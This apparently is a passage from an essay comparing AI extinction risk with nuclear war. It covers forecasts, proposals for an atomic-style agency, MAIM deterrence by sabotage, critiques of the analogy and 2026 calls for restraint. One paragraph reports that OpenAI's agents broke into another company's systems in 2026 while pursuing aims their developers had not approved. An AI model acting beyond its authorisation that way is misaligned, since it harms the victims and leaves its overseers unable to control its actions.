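In all four rows, AI is rated a greater risk than nuclear war, and in the three group estimates AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. The groups agree much less about the size of the risk. In the tournament, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

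Participants in the tournament also estimated the risk of catastrophes that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave AI a 2 per cent chance of causing one by 2100 and nuclear weapons a 4 per cent chance. They considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause mass death, but less likely to cause extinction. That fits the research on nuclear winter, which makes billions of deaths plausible but gives little support for human extinction.

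These figures are judgements by people who had no past human extinctions to learn from. The conference participants had chosen to attend a meeting about catastrophes, and the AI experts may have entered their field because they were worried about AI. The superforecasters have been good at predicting events a few months or years ahead, but that skill may not extend to 2100. Even their low figure for nuclear war, about 1 in 1,350, is higher than Luke Oman's estimate of at most 1 in 10,000, even though Oman assumed an enormous war had already happened.

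AI researchers have answered larger surveys that left out nuclear war. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 machine-learning researchers, and 352 responded. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". That category could include lesser disasters, though people often cite the figure as the probability of extinction. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median probability they gave for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, which may have made researchers more or less worried.

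The causes in such surveys also overlap. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI could count under pandemics or AI, and a nuclear war that began with a false warning from an AI system could count under nuclear war or AI. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett draws on 18 months of meetings with specialists and concludes that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing dangers as well as adding a new one. If so, some of the risk that forecasters assign to nuclear war is also risk from AI.

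### An atomic agency, a Manhattan Project and deterrence by sabotage

Two weeks before the statement, Altman told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also proposed an equivalent for AI. IAEA inspectors visit power stations and fuel plants, check the nuclear material there against each country's records, and look for signs that any has been diverted to weapons. An AI agency might similarly count advanced computer chips, because training the most capable systems takes thousands of them.

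Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 partly to prevent the spread of bombs, but also to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military side. Supporters of a similar agency for AI tend to leave out the second motive. An AI company that calls for one may also have both kinds of motive.

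Others took the Manhattan Project as their model. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to race for advanced AI. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Advocates of international inspection and advocates of a national race can thus both use the nuclear comparison.

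In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected the race. Hendrycks had organised the 2023 statement, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran a company that supplied training data for AI. They argued that satellites would easily spot a giant computing centre in the American desert, and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to dominate it or lose control of the AI. They thought a voluntary halt was no more realistic, because armed forces want the most dangerous capabilities and nobody could check that others had stopped.

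Their alternative was deterrence. Mutual assured destruction is the situation in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They described five levels of action:

- spying on a developer's staff and messages
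- secret sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the system turns out poorly
- open cyberattacks on computing centres or their power supply
- physical attacks on those buildings
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

They also wanted countries to agree on these levels in advance, put computing centres far from cities and let each other inspect them, so that nobody would mistake an ordinary chatbot service for a bid for dominance.

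In some respects MAIM is closer to Bostrom's 2002 paper than to nuclear deterrence. Bostrom argued that countries might need to use force against a state that refused to control dangerous nanotechnology. Under MAIM, states stop a project before it is finished, whereas under nuclear deterrence they punish an attack after it happens.

The difference matters because losing a project harms a government much less than losing a country. Suppose, with invented figures, that victory is worth 100 points to a government, sabotage of its AI project loses it 20, and nuclear retaliation loses it 10,000. A nuclear attack with a 99 per cent chance of escaping retaliation is still a bad bet, since 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1. An AI project is worth trying with only a 20 per cent chance of escaping sabotage, since 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4. Rivals would therefore have to find and stop nearly every project,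 and a government that failed could try again. Threats against other targets would increase the penalty, but much of the deterrence would then come from its older forms.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading powers. Their best example is Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines. Stuxnet shows that secret sabotage is possible, but it did not end Iran's nuclear programme. They also repeat the story that a calculation put the risk of igniting the atmosphere below Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million, although no such calculation is known.

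### What researchers use the comparison for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover military strategy, international institutions, domestic safety rules, and the early years of nuclear technology. Hatz found that most of the researchers were well aware of how the two technologies differ, and that they used the comparison in three ways that did not require the technologies to be much alike.

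Some researchers borrowed concepts to study competition between AI developers, combining a theory of arms races with a theory of patent races. Their model suggested that safety work could sometimes increase the danger, because a developer who feels safer may release a less mature system sooner. It also suggested that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

Researchers also looked for mistakes to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 partly because it would have preserved American dominance, so a treaty that preserves one country's lead in AI may fail for the same reason. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that a developer who relies on secrecy to keep rivals behind, and puts off safety research until the last moment, will probably have much less time than expected.

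Finally, the comparison with nuclear war made ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Anyone who suggests international control of AI can cite the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy as a precedent.

Hatz makes a convincing case that the comparison is useful for research, though her method favoured that conclusion. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not examine a nuclear case in enough detail, which would exclude many writers who simply reject the comparison. None of her three uses for the comparison shows how dangerous AI is. A researcher can learn from the failure of the 1946 plan while thinking extinction from AI is very unlikely.

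### Is AI too different from the bomb?

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. It points out that governments created nuclear controls after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so governments have less reason to accept strict limits.

Röhrlich considers this account of nuclear history too simple. Several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the weapons from spreading, and the IAEA opened only in 1957. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could destroy a city, but not that bombs could kill everyone. The 1955 argument that nuclear war could cause extinction relied on reasoning from fallout. The argument about AI also relies on reasoning, but the physicists' had firmer foundations because they could measure the ash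 from the Bravo test. On waiting for proof, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a demonstration of an existential risk "might itself be the end".

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that catastrophe should be considered less likely because, sixty years after Good's paper, no machines had appeared that repeatedly improved themselves or planned against people's interests. But for most of those sixty years no machine was capable enough to do either, so the absence of such machines was weak evidence. The claim about planning is also out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while pursuing aims that their developers had not approved. The break-in was far from a threat to human survival, but it was the kind of behaviour the sceptics had said was missing.

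Private companies build nearly all advanced AI, while governments built the first bombs. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments two. This is a strong objection to governing AI through treaties alone, but governments already regulate private companies that run nuclear power stations and airlines. Several works in Hatz's review use those industries as models and recommend, for example, requiring developers to show that a system is safe enough before releasing it.

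In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares an American president's power to order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent with the power of a few company heads to release AI systems that could eventually harm millions. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. She also notes that the harm from AI would come later, when other people misused the system. A company that runs the system on its own computers therefore has more time to reconsider than a president does, but it cannot recall a system that people have already downloaded.

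Gibbons otherwise believes nuclear comparisons are steering American policy in the wrong direction. She wants the government to make time to deal with the many dangers of advanced AI, and a race modeled on the Manhattan Project would make that harder.

AI's general usefulness creates another difficulty. Klyman and Piliero see a clear line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. But an AI system that helps chemists find medicines might also help a terrorist find poisons. Röhrlich replies that governments had to negotiate the nuclear line, and that most nuclear crises have been about where it lies. France, for example, separates plutonium from used fuel to power its reactors. Still, inspectors can measure how enriched a country's uranium is, while no equivalent measurement separates safe AI systems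 from dangerous ones.

Inspection would also be harder. Moving a reactor across a border is difficult to hide, but anyone can copy the file that contains a trained AI system. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study of arms control Hatz discusses, thinks governments could reduce the problem to a size they have handled before by inspecting chips and preparing the methods early. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count them. But chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect than uranium, and counting them does nothing about a trained system that has already leaked. Inspecting chips is therefore much more promising for limiting the training of new systems than for controlling the use of existing ones.

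The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that people compare AI to the wrong kind of nuclear disaster. It likens AI to a nuclear winter rather than a sudden exchange of missiles, because the damage from a nuclear winter spreads through climate, farming and trade in ways that are hard to predict. This comparison fits dangers such as disinformation and growing dependence on machines better than it fits the scenario in *Superintelligence*, where a machine takes control before anyone can respond.

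### Does talk of extinction serve companies or hide present harm?

A month after the statement, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that executives and technologists from similar backgrounds were dominating the debate. Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wanted more attention for harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy.

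Swoboda and colleagues examined the logic of these charges and found no evidence that warnings about extinction had caused the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT, launched by OpenAI in November 2022, could explain both the funding and the warnings. They also noted that many academics and public figures without a stake in AI companies had signed the statement. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the argument does not depend on trusting him.

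Frightening talk may still encourage a race. Paul Boyer argued that the atomic scientists' warnings helped build support for more bombs, and the 2024 proposal for an AI Manhattan Project shows that some officials respond to a powerful technology by trying to get it first. A company can also benefit from warnings that its leaders believe. Altman, for example, could be sincerely worried and also welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

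*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, rests on the principle that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify taking it seriously. This is a good reason to study the risk, but it does not settle how much time and money to take from other problems. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), by the AI researchers Brauner and Chan, argues for dealing with present and future dangers together. Some measures would help with both. For instance, making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause would force them to consider bias as well as chemical weapons.

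The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms is one of the few in this debate that researchers have tested by experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, or how likely and serious the results would be.

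Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That would support the critics, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third study. In every group, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

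This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about governments, because participants read only five headlines on one afternoon, and ministers, unlike participants, must divide limited time and money among issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled. A study of how legislators and grant-making bodies divided their time before and after May 2023 would test the charge more directly.

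### Calls for restraint in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei still opposed a general pause, but that November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow the feedback loop that Good had described.

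These proposals were far more specific than the 2023 sentence, and they brought back the old suspicion. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

On 30 November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A delay costs a company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a signature. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company can do little by slowing down alone, and the atomic scientists wanted international control for the same reason.

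Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) reports that on 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. After Hiroshima, governments took twelve years to open the IAEA, and by then both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs.
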